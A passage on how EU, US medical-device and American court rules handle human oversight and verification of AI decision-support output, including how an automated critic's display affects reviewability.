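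The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some that help judges research or apply the law. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, and must keep logs. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the courts (Nagl). For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

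American law takes a different approach, exempting some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on applying these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

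A company can still seek to market software that falls outside the exemption as a medical device, so the exemption does not prohibit automated decisions, but it does affect how a developer should design a critic. A critic that shows its verdict on each criterion and the passage behind it gives a doctor something to review and a basis for disagreeing, which the word "passed" alone does not. An assistant that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption, whatever its critic displays.

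The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers should verify AI output, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. In March 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges may apply. The rule requires anyone who uses AI, including people without a lawyer, to review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they have done so.

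Williams objects that such rules rely on careful reading, which can reveal a fabricated case but not a controlling precedent that the filing omits. The lawyer has to redo the research to find such a precedent, whether or not a critic has approved the filing.
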